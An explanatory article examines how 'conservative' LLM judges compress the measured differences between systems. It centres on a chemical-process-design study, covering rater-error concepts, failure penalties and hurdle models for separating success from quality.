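# Conservative LLM judges: how strict scoring can shrink the measured differences between systems

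## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean for one to be conservative?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to read and write in response to instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade another system's output, either by giving it a score or by picking the better of two outputs. Researchers use judges to compare chatbots, mark essays and rate summaries, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many tasks have no answer key that a simpler program could check against.

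Researchers who call an LLM judge "conservative" may mean that it gives low scores, that it stays near the middle of the scale, or that it gives high scores only on explicit evidence. The distinction matters because papers often use judges' scores to decide which of two systems is better and by how much. The three behaviors affect the gap between the systems' scores differently, and giving low scores does not by itself change it.

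### How a judge arrives at a score

A judge's prompt normally contains the task, the output to grade and a rubric (written scoring criteria). It often includes a reference answer too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), for example, each judge received a question from the Thai bar examination, the official answer, one student's answer and the grading rules that human examiners use, but no graded examples. It had to choose one of eight tiers, give a score within that tier's range on a scale from 0 to 10, and justify the score in a paragraph.

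Many rubrics divide quality into dimensions, such as safety or coherence, and the judge gives a dimension score for each. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes two ways to get an overall score from these. One is to average the dimension scores, and the other is to have the judge form an overall verdict with those scores in view. For summaries and translations, researchers often ask only for an overall score.

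An average can give some dimensions more weight than others. The rubric in *Taming Variability* (2025), written for short factual answers, puts 0.60 on correctness, 0.20 on faithfulness, 0.15 on completeness and 0.05 on clarity. Take an invented answer that earns 90, 80, 60 and 100 on these, out of 100. Its weighted average is

0.60 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 84.

Ten points less on correctness would lower this answer's overall score by 6 points, while ten points less on clarity would lower it by half a point. So even if the judge makes no mistakes, a real difference between two systems can almost disappear from the overall score because it lies in a dimension with little weight.

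Other rubrics add caps on the score, which averaging the criteria can't do. *FindLink* (2026) tells its judge to weigh five criteria equally and give each answer to a scientific question one score from 0 to 5. But the judge should normally give no more than 2 if the evidence doesn't support a central claim, however good the rest of the answer is.

### Scoring one output, or comparing two

Li and colleagues write a judgment as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the outputs it evaluates and R is the result. When n = 1, the judge scores each output without seeing any others, which is called pointwise scoring. When n = 2, it compares two outputs, which is called pairwise comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes prompts of both kinds. In one, the judge scores the helpfulness of a single response from 1 to 5. In the other, it sees two responses and only decides which is more factually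 accurate, or declares a tie.

Both formats took hold in 2023. Before then, automatic grading of text relied largely on measures such as ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. In March, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a task description and the definition of one dimension of quality, then had it write its own grading steps and give a score from 1 to 5. On news summaries, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), compared with 0.17 for one version of ROUGE. In June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts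 agreed with one another on 81%. They also found that LLM judges favored answers in certain positions, long answers and possibly their own writing.

Zheng and colleagues also note that pairwise comparison takes many more judgments as systems are added. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring needs only one score per output, but its scores are likely to change more when the judge model changes, and it may miss subtle differences between outputs. Their own results fit this last point, because pointwise scoring produced more ties. GPT-4 matched the human experts about equally well in either format when ties were excluded, but when ties were counted, agreement was 66% for pairwise comparison and about 60% for pointwise scoring.

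Harsh standards largely cancel out in a pairwise comparison because the judge applies them to both outputs. However, a single verdict of "A is better" doesn't show how much better A is. Pointwise scores seem to show this, since we can subtract one system's average from another's, but how meaningful the difference is depends on how the judge spaces its scores.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

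The most familiar meaning is harshness: the judge gives everything a lower score than a reference grader would.

The second is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had LLMs score patients' drawings of a clock face, a common screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to score the worst drawings too high and the best ones too low. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues call this "scoring conservatism", though scoring the worst drawings too high is generous. Liu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023, when one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominated the scores on some tasks.

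In the third meaning, a conservative judge requires stronger evidence before giving credit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judge prompts that differ only in this evidence threshold. Under the conservative prompt, the judge gives credit only for what is "directly observable" in the response, and none for indirect or ambiguous support. Under the permissive prompt, the judge also credits whatever the response as a whole reasonably supports. Neither prompt includes an instruction to score low, so a response that spells everything out can still get full marks under the conservative one.

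An invented example shows how the three differ. Five design reports, A to E, have reference scores for safety of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The harsh judge takes two points off each score. The middle-seeking judge halves each score's distance from 5, the midpoint. The evidence-seeking judge gives the reference scores, but caps a report at 5 if it omits its safety calculations, as only report D does.

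| Report | Reference | Low scores | Near the middle | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The harsh judge has the lowest average, but it leaves every difference unchanged. E still beats A by 8 points and D still beats C by 2, because the same deduction cancels in a subtraction: (8 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 8 − 6. It also cancels in a weighted overall score, provided that the deduction on each dimension is the same for every system. Results that depend on the absolute level do change. With a pass mark of 5, report C now fails. D's lead over C also grows from 33% to 50%, so a harsh judge can make an improvement look larger to a reader who thinks in ratios.

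The middle-seeking judge keeps the order and halves every gap. This compression makes a better system look barely better. The evidence-seeking judge puts D below C, reversing their order, and widens the gap between D and E from 2 points to 5. Its effect depends on which outputs show their evidence. It would have given C, D and E the same 5 if all five reports had left out their calculations, and would have matched the reference exactly if none had. Whether this dependence is a fault depends on what the score is for. If a reviewer cannot approve a design without the calculations, D arguably deserves its 5.

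The judges in the last two columns behave quite differently, but their averages differ by only a tenth of a point. A reader therefore can't tell from a lower average which habit produced it.

Real prompts tend to mix these habits. The strict prompt for Korean essays in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) instructs the judge to score "very strictly and conservatively" and to assume that the essay has flaws, which sounds like the first habit. It also requires a score of 3 or below on any criterion without specific evidence, which is the third. Because 3 is the midpoint of the five-point scale, decent essays with little specific evidence could cluster there, much as they would under a judge with the second habit. If scores from such a prompt bunch together, it is hard to tell which instruction caused this.

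Pairwise comparison has its own version of the evidence rule. Zheng and colleagues use "conservative" to describe running the judge twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, and declaring a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. This guards against bias toward the first answer, but it also records some narrow but real wins as ties.

Papers do not always specify which habit they mean by "conservative." *From Text to Simulation* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated chemical process design, attributes small gaps between systems to a "conservative scoring mechanism" but does not define the phrase.

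### What researchers on human raters already called these habits

Long before LLMs existed, psychologists found and named the same problems in people who rated soldiers, employees and pupils. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the main terms to the 1920s and early 1930s. Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, and in 1922 Kingsbury wrote of high and low raters and of a "fear of making distinctions". The term "lenient" followed in 1929 and "severe" in 1931.

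**Severity** is the habit of scoring harshly, and leniency is its opposite. Saal and colleagues found that researchers measured severity in two ways. Some asked whether ratings fell below what the person's performance warranted, and others asked whether they fell below the middle of the scale. The second measure is easier to compute but much worse, because a low average may simply mean that the work was poor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of LLMs as essay graders, follows the first approach and measures severity against human scores. Some reference of this kind is necessary for severity to describe the judge rather than the essays.

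**Central tendency** is a rater's reluctance to use the extremes of the scale, so that scores cluster around the midpoint. **Restriction of range** is broader, because the scores can cluster anywhere, and the rater fails to tell good from bad. Saal and colleagues stress this distinction. Central tendency always restricts the range, but a rater who gives everyone a 2 out of 10 restricts it just as much without scoring near the midpoint. A judge can therefore be severe and also compress its scores. These are still separate properties, since severity affects the average score and compression affects the spread, and *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) likewise places harshness and centrality on separate continua.

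**Halo** occurs when a rater lets a general impression influence every dimension score, so that five scores may hold little more information than one. High correlations between dimensions do not prove halo, because good work is often good in several respects. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation that remains after the statistical model accounts for essay quality. Scoring each dimension in a separate LLM call halved this remaining correlation.

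**Floor and ceiling effects** occur when scores reach the end of the scale. If the harsh judge in the example took off three points instead of two, report A would fall to −1 and report B to 1. The scale stops at 0, so A gets 0, and the gap between the reports shrinks from 2 to 1. A harsh judge preserves differences only when no score would fall below the bottom of the scale. Lenient judges shrink differences in the same way at the top. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave every summary from one system 5 out of 5 for consistency. Because those scores did not vary, their correlation with the human scores could not be computed.

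Even when researchers use the same name for a rating error, different ways of measuring it can give conflicting results. Saal and colleagues report a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form showed less leniency or severity when measured by average ratings, but the other showed less when measured by the skew of the same ratings. So even a paper that uses the term "severe" instead of "conservative" has to state what it calculated.

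### When the low score is the permissive one

So far a high score has meant good work, but on many scales a high score means a worse output, including those that rate how harmful or risky an output is. *Taming Variability* converts a quality score J out of 100 into 1 − J/100, which it calls "severity", meaning the seriousness of the error, not the harshness of the rater. A strict judge that gives low quality scores will therefore produce high severity scores.

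If the judge rates harm directly, low scores are the permissive ones. Suppose the reference scores in the table are harm ratings and a filter blocks anything above 5. The filter should block C, D and E, but if the judge takes two points off every score, it lets C through. An evidence rule also becomes permissive, because a judge that counts harm only when it is directly observable will pass outputs whose danger is only implied.

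A judge that stays near the middle of either kind of scale raises low scores and lowers high ones, and these two errors can have very different consequences. On the clock-drawing test, a low score is the warning sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that lowering a perfect drawing from 5 to 4 mainly adds false alarms and extra reviews, while raising a badly impaired drawing towards the middle may lead a clinic to miss a patient who needs help. A doctor would probably not call raising that patient's score conservative.

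## What did the chemical process study blame on its conservative judge?

Before a company builds a chemical plant, its engineers simulate the process. They choose units such as reactors and distillation columns, connect them with streams of material, and set operating conditions such as temperature and pressure. Software then tries to solve the equations that link all of these, and the simulation converges if it finds a valid solution. Simulations often fail to converge because a change to one unit affects the rest of the process, and engineers can spend weeks turning a rough design into a working simulation.

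Tian and colleagues built a system that does this work from a written request, such as "design an ethylene cracking process". Their paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The system got far more simulations to converge than other automated methods, but its designs scored only a little higher on each dimension. The researchers blamed the conservative judge for the small difference in scores.

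### How the system designs and grades a process

The system has four agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and tools. All four run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One agent turns the request into a structured list of requirements. Another chooses the units and how they connect (the topology). A third sets the operating conditions and sends the resulting file to the simulation software.

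The fourth agent, the evaluation agent, is the judge. It receives the design and the simulation results and scores the design on economic feasibility, environmental sustainability, safety, technical feasibility and topology. The overall score is a weighted average of these scores, reduced by a penalty if the simulation fails. The judge also suggests improvements, and the system tries again, for about 15 rounds.

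Chemical engineers wrote the test dataset, Simona, which contains 1,000 process descriptions. They made some descriptions nearly complete specifications and deliberately left important information out of others. Tian and colleagues compared their system with two single models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the simulation file directly. They also compared it with four general frameworks for building teams of agents (Swarm, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) and with three human experts working by hand. Of the six automated alternatives, MetaGPT did best on every dimension and in convergence rate.

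| | GPT-4o | MetaGPT | New method | Experts | New method's lead over MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 73.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 4.6 |
| Environment | 77.2 | 79.9 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 6.1 |
| Safety | 71.4 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 3.8 |
| Technical feasibility | 75.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 5.5 |
| Topology | 69.8 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 5.1 |
| Convergence rate | 23.4% | 49.2% | 80.3% | 100% | 31.1 |

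The new method's simulations converged on 31 more tasks per hundred than MetaGPT's, but its dimension scores were only 3.8 to 6.1 points higher. Tian and colleagues attribute the lack of "substantial advantages across individual dimensions" to the "conservative scoring mechanism in the evaluation agent".

Whether these gaps are small is debatable. The same paper describes the experts' lead of 1.4 points in economics as "clear superiority", though it also cites their topologies and computed results as evidence. When the researchers removed the agent that interprets the request, the dimension scores fell by 2.6 to 3.3 points, which they call a significant decrease. By that standard, a lead of five points is large, and it looks small mainly in comparison with the difference in convergence.

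### Does a conservative judge explain the gaps?

The explanation fails if "conservative" means harsh. GPT-4o's designs have a weighted average of 74, although 76.6% of its simulations did not converge. There is no reference score to measure severity against, but that average doesn't look harsh. Harshness wouldn't shrink the gaps anyway, because these scores are too high for the bottom of the scale to compress them much.

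Tian and colleagues do not specify whether the dimension averages include failed runs. If the averages exclude them, the 74 covers only the quarter or so of GPT-4o's simulations that converged, which the researchers believe were simple processes with detailed specifications. The table would then compare GPT-4o's easiest tasks with a harder mix from the new method, and this alone could narrow the gap.

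Central tendency fits the numbers better. All 45 dimension averages in the main comparison, which covers nine sets of designs, lie between 69.8 and 87.2. Restriction of range would be the more precise term, since the averages cluster around 80 and not around the midpoint. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), where it graded several models' answers to a Polish legal examination. It scored all of them more leniently than the human examiners did but still compressed the differences, giving 90 points to the best work and 85 to a much worse one.

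But the averages can't show that this happened here. A judge that gave half the designs 60 and the other half 100 would average 80 while using a wide part of the scale. We would need the distribution of individual scores to tell.

A judge that demands explicit evidence could also produce small gaps. A simulation file doesn't have to contain an estimate of investment returns or an accident analysis, so such a judge might find the same evidence missing from every design and give them all similar scores. I would expect those scores to be lower than these, but this explanation is hard to rule out without the judge's prompt.

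Tian and colleagues do not include the judge's prompt. They report no score distribution, repeat runs, human check of the judge or comparison with a less conservative judge. The only relevant setting they give is a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's output less random. This should keep repeated scores similar, but it doesn't make them accurate or well spaced.

The missing prompt matters because prompts can change how strict a judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

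A human check would have been useful too. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for LLM judges, recommends that researchers report how they evaluated their judge's scores. LLM judges of engineering work can disagree even with a detailed rubric. In *MechFoundry* (2026), two panels of LLM reviewers, one running Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra, graded engineering simulations as high, moderate or low. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No human engineer graded the simulations, so it is unclear which panel was more accurate.

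LLMs can put some engineering results in a sensible order. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) describes a small check in which people and three LLM judges ranked 15 test cases against each of 30 sets of design requirements. The judges' rankings had average correlations of 0.80 to 0.83 with the human ones. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the spacing between scores, so a judge could rank the cases this well and still compress every gap.

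If the judge does compress differences, the comparison with the experts is also weaker. Tian and colleagues consider their system comparable to the experts on every dimension except economics, and the scores on those comparable dimensions differ by at most 0.4 points. But a judge that shrinks a large lead over MetaGPT to five points could also shrink an expert's real lead to almost nothing. It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 tasks the experts completed. They took 2.3 hours per design on average, so splitting all the tasks among the three experts would have taken each of them about 19 working weeks.

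### The designs may be similar in quality

A simpler explanation is that MetaGPT's designs are nearly as good as the new method's, and the judge scored them accordingly. Convergence depends partly on details such as the parameters' initial values, so a sensible design can fail to converge for reasons that have little to do with its cost or safety.

The study's ablations, experiments that remove one part of the system at a time, fit this explanation. Removing the tree search that explores alternative designs lowered the convergence rate by 5.5 percentage points but the dimension scores by only 0.5 to 1.6. Removing the agent that interprets the request lowered convergence by only 1.4 percentage points but the scores by about three. Convergence and the judge's scores apparently measure rather different things, so a system can have a big lead in one without a big lead in the other.

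A comparison without an LLM judge also found that different systems produced similar designs. In *CRAFTS*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the architecture from *From Text to Simulation* and those of two rival systems, and ran all three on GPT-5 mini. They compared the resulting designs with reference designs for 82 requests and scored how well the lists of units matched, from 0 to 1. The rebuilt architecture scored 0.456, and its rivals scored 0.454 and 0.486. Larger differences were possible on this scale, since the researchers' own system scored 0.815.

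This support is only indirect because the rebuilt versions may differ from the originals, MetaGPT was not among them, and matching a reference is not the same as being cheap or safe. The three systems also completed similar shares of the requests (68% to 77%), whereas the new method and MetaGPT differ greatly in convergence.

Tian and colleagues suggest that their designs are much better economically. In a process that separates benzene from toluene, they note that AutoGen's design lacks loops for recycling product that misses its specification. They add that the topologies look similar while the economic performance "differs dramatically", but give no cost figures. Over the whole dataset, the judge's scores for AutoGen and the new method differed slightly more in topology (7.2 points) than in economics (6.4). Either the example is unusual or the scores don't reflect much of the economic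 difference.

### The judge may not see what makes a design fail

Designs that look equally plausible can differ greatly in correctness. In *CeProAgents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs turn written descriptions into chemical process diagrams. Most of the models usually produced diagrams that were valid in form, but the share that was fully correct ranged from 10% for two models to 63% for the best. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap when they tested a code-generation method on 53 engineering problems. The method produced numerical results for 62% of the problems, but solutions that met the physical and practical constraints for only 6%.

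A judge that works mainly from the text could easily miss such faults. *DevBench* (2026), a code generation benchmark, includes a review of 50 cases in which an LLM judge that couldn't run the code scored it too high or too low. The score was too high in 31 of them, most often because the code looked plausible but contained a subtle logical error.

The evaluation agent has an advantage here because it receives the simulation results, but it is unclear how much they affect its dimension scores. The published overall scores match what we would get if failed designs scored as well on average as converged ones before the failure penalty. This match would be striking if the researchers averaged the scores of individual runs, but uninformative if they calculated the overall scores from the averages in the table.

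Like a cautious judge, a judge that can't detect a fault will make a good system and a bad one look alike. But the remedy is different, because telling the judge to use the whole scale won't help if it lacks the information to tell the designs apart.

A calculation could replace the judge for some dimensions. The benchmark in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) simulates engineering designs and uses the results to derive both a pass or fail result and a score from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues could similarly have estimated operating costs from the simulated flows and energy use of the converged designs. A large cost difference between the new method and MetaGPT would suggest that the judge's scores hid a real difference, while a small one would support the scores.

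### The judge also guides the search

The evaluation agent grades the finished designs and also helps the new method find them. The method uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options and spends more effort on branches that look promising. It starts with three complete designs and creates three variants of each one it selects. The method uses the judge's scores to help choose which designs to develop, and the other agents use its comments to revise them. In the final choice, solution quality counts for 70%, how often the search visited a design for 20%, and stability for 10%.

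This could favor the new method, since it searches for designs that this judge scores highly, including any it overrates. Suppose a search produces 15 equally good designs, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring design would be overrated by about 5 points on average, which is roughly the new method's lead over MetaGPT. The real effect is probably smaller, because related designs are likely to share errors and the final choice doesn't depend on quality alone. Scoring the chosen design again with the same judge might not correct the overrating, because the judge could repeat its error.

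Removing the tree search lowered the scores by at most 1.6 points, but this ablation doesn't settle the matter because that version still used the judge's feedback. It ran for about seven rounds and stopped when its scores no longer improved. A better test would use a judge that played no part in the search to score the final designs.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) shows how badly a design loop can go wrong when it relies on an LLM judge. In its system, an LLM proposes changes to a building's structure and a physics engine checks whether the design meets the building code. When the researchers used an LLM judge's verdict instead of the engine's and changed nothing else, 58% of the accepted designs did not comply. The evaluation agent has an advantage over that judge because it can use simulation results, but the new method can still exploit its remaining errors.

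Earlier scores may also influence later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether judges score a text differently when told it is a revision and shown its previous score. According to its subtitle, prior scores "compromise evaluation independence". Tian and colleagues' system uses a record of past attempts to guide new ones, but they don't specify whether the judge sees its earlier scores.

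The judge and the new method's design agents also share a base model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of a different field, recommends using separate model families for generating and judging, partly to reduce the risk of circular evaluation. The study includes one rough check on whether GPT-4o favors its own work. As the judge, GPT-4o gave almost the same weighted average, about 74, to the designs it wrote directly and to those Claude Sonnet 4 wrote directly. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-4o could still have favored its own designs if Claude's were better.

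Favoritism and a search guided by the judge would both tend to widen the new method's lead, while compression would narrow it. The five-point gap could be too small or too large, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

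## What does an overall score mean when some simulations fail?

The dimension scores reflect only the judge's opinion of the designs. The overall score also reflects failed simulations, and there the new method has a much bigger lead over MetaGPT, 73.88 to 51.98. Tian and colleagues attribute their high overall scores mainly to the convergence rate. Based on their published figures, convergence accounts for about five-sixths of the lead, and the judge's scores account for the rest.

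### How the overall score works

The overall score is based on a weighted average of five dimension scores, with weights of 0.35 for economics, 0.25 for environment, 0.15 each for safety and technical feasibility, and 0.10 for topology. If the simulation fails to converge, the system multiplies this average by the failure penalty, λ = 0.3. A design with a weighted average of 80 therefore gets 80 if it converges and 24 if it doesn't.

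Tian and colleagues give this formula for one round of the search and do not specify how they combined the results of 1,000 tasks. Suppose that a system's failed designs are as good on average, before the penalty, as its converged ones. Let Q be the weighted average of the system's dimension averages and c its convergence rate. A share c of the designs then scores Q on average and the rest score λQ, so the overall score is

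S = cQ + (1 − c)λQ = Q × (λ + (1 − λ)c).

With λ = 0.3, the multiplier in brackets is 0.3 + 0.7c. For the new method, Q is 85.70 and c is 0.803, so the overall score is 85.70 × 0.8621 = 73.88. This relation does not appear in the paper, but it reproduces all nine published overall scores to within about 0.01.

| | Weighted average (Q) | Convergence rate | Multiplier | Product | Published overall score |
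|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.075 | 23.4% | 0.4638 | 34.36 | 34.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.950 | 21.2% | 0.4484 | 33.16 | 33.16 |
| Swarm | 79.825 | 45.4% | 0.6178 | 49.32 | 49.32 |
| AutoGen | 79.125 | 44.3% | 0.6101 | 48.27 | 48.27 |
| CrewAI | 78.895 | 47.6% | 0.6332 | 49.96 | 49.95 |
| MetaGPT | 80.660 | 49.2% | 0.6444 | 51.98 | 51.98 |
| New method without thermodynamic analysis | 85.170 | 79.6% | 0.8572 | 73.01 | 73.01 |
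| New method | 85.700 | 80.3% | 0.8621 | 73.88 | 73.88 |
| Experts | 86.160 | 100% | 1 | 86.16 | 86.16 |

### Most of the lead comes from convergence

The new method's overall score is 1.42 times MetaGPT's, the product of a weighted average 1.06 times as high and a multiplier 1.34 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, 83% of the lead comes from convergence and 17% from judged quality. The split is similar in points: if MetaGPT kept its own dimension scores but had the new method's convergence rate, it would score 69.5, closing 17.6 of the 21.9 points between them.

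The nominal weights therefore give a poor idea of what drives the overall score. Economics has the largest weight, but one more point on economics would raise MetaGPT's overall score by 0.23, while one more percentage point of convergence would raise it by 0.56. The systems also differ much more in convergence. Including the experts, convergence rates span 79 percentage points, while economics scores span 14 points.

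A judge that compresses differences therefore has fairly little effect on the overall score. Suppose the judge halved the true quality gap, and MetaGPT's designs deserved a weighted average of 75.6 instead of 80.7. Correcting this would increase the new method's overall lead from 21.9 points to about 25. A large overall lead is thus weak evidence that the new method's converged designs are much better.

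### Were the failed designs as good as the converged ones?

The formula assumes that failed designs scored as well on average as the others before the penalty, which would be surprising. The judge sees the simulation results, so it has a reason to give failed designs lower scores before the penalty is applied. Failures are also probably more common on difficult tasks, where designs are likely to be worse.

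The close match in the table is some evidence on this question, but it may not settle it. If MetaGPT's converged designs were just one point better on average than its failed ones, an overall score averaged from individual runs would differ from the formula's result by at least 0.15 points. The actual difference is less than 0.01.

But the rounding suggests that Tian and colleagues calculated the overall scores from the averages in their table, which would make the match uninformative. They round the dimension averages to one decimal place, which can shift the recalculated overall scores by roughly 0.01. If they had calculated the published scores from individual runs, five or six of the nine should differ from the recalculated ones in the second decimal place. Only CrewAI's does, and a match this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

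The dimension averages don't show how good the failed designs were either. If they cover all runs, MetaGPT's 80.66 could come from an average of 90 for converged designs and 71.6 for failed ones, while the new method's 85.70 could come from 87 and 80.4. These splits are invented, but they fit the published averages, and under them MetaGPT's converged designs would score higher than the new method's.

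### How much should a failed design count?

The failure penalty strongly affects the size of the lead. The next table applies the formula with other values of λ. It also shows how many points the new method would lose without its tree search, or without the agent that interprets the request. Tian and colleagues do not publish overall scores for these two ablations, so the losses are calculated from their dimension scores and convergence rates.

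| λ | New method | MetaGPT | Lead | Loss without tree search | Loss without request agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8 | 39.7 | 29.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 73.9 | 52.0 | 21.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 85.7 | 80.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The tree search looks like the more valuable component at the published λ of 0.3, but the request agent does once λ exceeds about 0.5. Changing λ can also change the order of competing systems. CrewAI beats Swarm at λ = 0.3 because more of its simulations converge, but Swarm's designs have slightly higher dimension scores, so Swarm would win at any λ above about 0.59.

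There is a good case for setting λ to zero. A simulation that hasn't converged provides no valid flows or energy use, so an engineer can't use it to estimate what the plant would cost to run. The judge can still score such a design, but it has to base its economics score on little more than the design's plausibility.

The case for partial credit is that some failed scripts are nearly correct. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) had eight LLMs write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Each LLM wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. If a script didn't run, the researchers replaced its description of the forces between atoms with a dummy version and tried again. None of Claude Opus 4's ten scripts for melting nickel ran at first, but all ten ran after the replacement, and eight were correct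 in every other respect. An expert could probably have repaired those eight quickly, so a score of zero seems too harsh. But on the hardest task, a high-speed impact, only 2 of the 80 scripts went from failing to running after the replacement.

One value of λ can't suit both tasks. Ideally, the credit for a failed design would depend on how much work it takes to repair, but multiplying the judge's score by a fixed λ doesn't measure that. It gives the most credit to the failed designs with the highest scores, even if they are hard to repair.

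In Tian and colleagues' system, λ also helps guide the search, which returns to failed designs that look promising. If λ were zero, all failed designs would get the same score, and the search would have more trouble picking out the promising ones. This is a sensible reason to use a positive λ while searching, but it is unrelated to how much a failed design is worth to a user, so the final comparison could use a different value.

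### Why not leave out the failed runs?

A success-only score avoids having to choose λ, but it can rank the worse system first. Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. System A solves only the easy tasks, and system B solves all twenty.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the 10 easy tasks | 85 | 88 |
| Average on the 10 hard tasks | all failed | 78 |
| Success-only score | 85 | 83 |
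| Score with failures as zero | 42.5 | 83 |

B scores three points higher than A on the tasks that both solve, and it also solves ten hard tasks that A can't. But B's success-only score is two points lower than A's, because the hard tasks lower its average by five points. A fails those tasks, so its average excludes them.

In the LAMMPS study, GPT-5.4 wrote 8 scripts that ran without changes, and 7 of them were accurate (88%). Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 24 that ran, and 20 were accurate (83%). GPT-5.4 looks slightly better, but the two models' running scripts were equally accurate on each task. For both models, all were accurate on the two easier tasks and none were on the hardest. Claude's percentage is lower only because a larger share of its running scripts was for the hardest task. Of the 30 scripts each model wrote, 67% of Claude's and 23% of GPT-5.4's were accurate. Holbrook and colleagues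 checked these newer models' scripts automatically rather than by hand, so the counts are less certain than for the older models.

Leaving out failures can also make systems look more alike, even without an LLM judge. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents build models of machines and control systems in the simulation program Simulink. Each Simulink model had to exist, run, and contain the required parts and connections before automated tests in the simulation scored it on up to six dimensions. Claude Opus 4.8 met these conditions in 77% of runs and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B in 6%. Opus led by 45 points on accuracy when failures counted as zero, but by 13 when only the qualifying Simulink models were included. The scores came from simulations, so a conservative judge can't explain the smaller gap.

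The order reversed on one dimension, control and causal integrity. Among qualifying models, Qwen3.8-27B scored 57.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 53.6. When failures counted as zero, GPT-5.5 led by 44.9 to 4.9. The reversal probably occurred because Qwen's few successes were on easier tasks, although *SimuVerity* does not compare the two agents on the tasks where both succeeded.

### Separating success from quality

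Medical statisticians have the same problem and call it truncation by death. Suppose a trial compares patients' quality of life a year after two treatments. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure, so the better treatment may have the lower average because it kept the sickest patients alive. A fairer comparison would include only patients who would survive under either treatment, but each patient receives only one, so the trial can't directly observe which patients those are.

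Benchmarks have an advantage here because researchers can give both systems the same tasks and then compare quality on the tasks that both solved. In the invented example, this comparison gives B its correct lead of three points.

A hurdle model, also called a two-part model, separates the probability of clearing a hurdle, such as convergence, from the size of the outcome once it is cleared. If failures count as zero, the average score is the success rate multiplied by the average score among successes. In *SimuVerity*, experts sorted 95 of Claude Opus 4.8's models by how closely their structure resembled a reference model. In the most similar group, 87.2% of models qualified and averaged 59.8, so the group's average is 52.1 when failures count as zero. Of the 13 least similar models, 69.2% qualified and averaged 61.2, which gives 42.4. The least similar group has the highest average among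 qualifying models but the lowest once failures count, because only 69.2% of its models qualified.

The economist John Cragg developed models of this kind in 1971 and applied them to the demand for durable goods. Whether a household buys a car this year may have different causes from how much it spends on one. The same seems true of process design, judging by the ablations.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) applies Cragg's approach to AI agents that must find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. A run that exceeds its time limit gets no score, and the paper reports the completion rate separately. A completed run must then clear a second hurdle, beating a trivial answer by a set margin, to count as a genuine attempt. In a task on galaxies, 76% of runs finished, but more than half of those did not clear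 the second hurdle.

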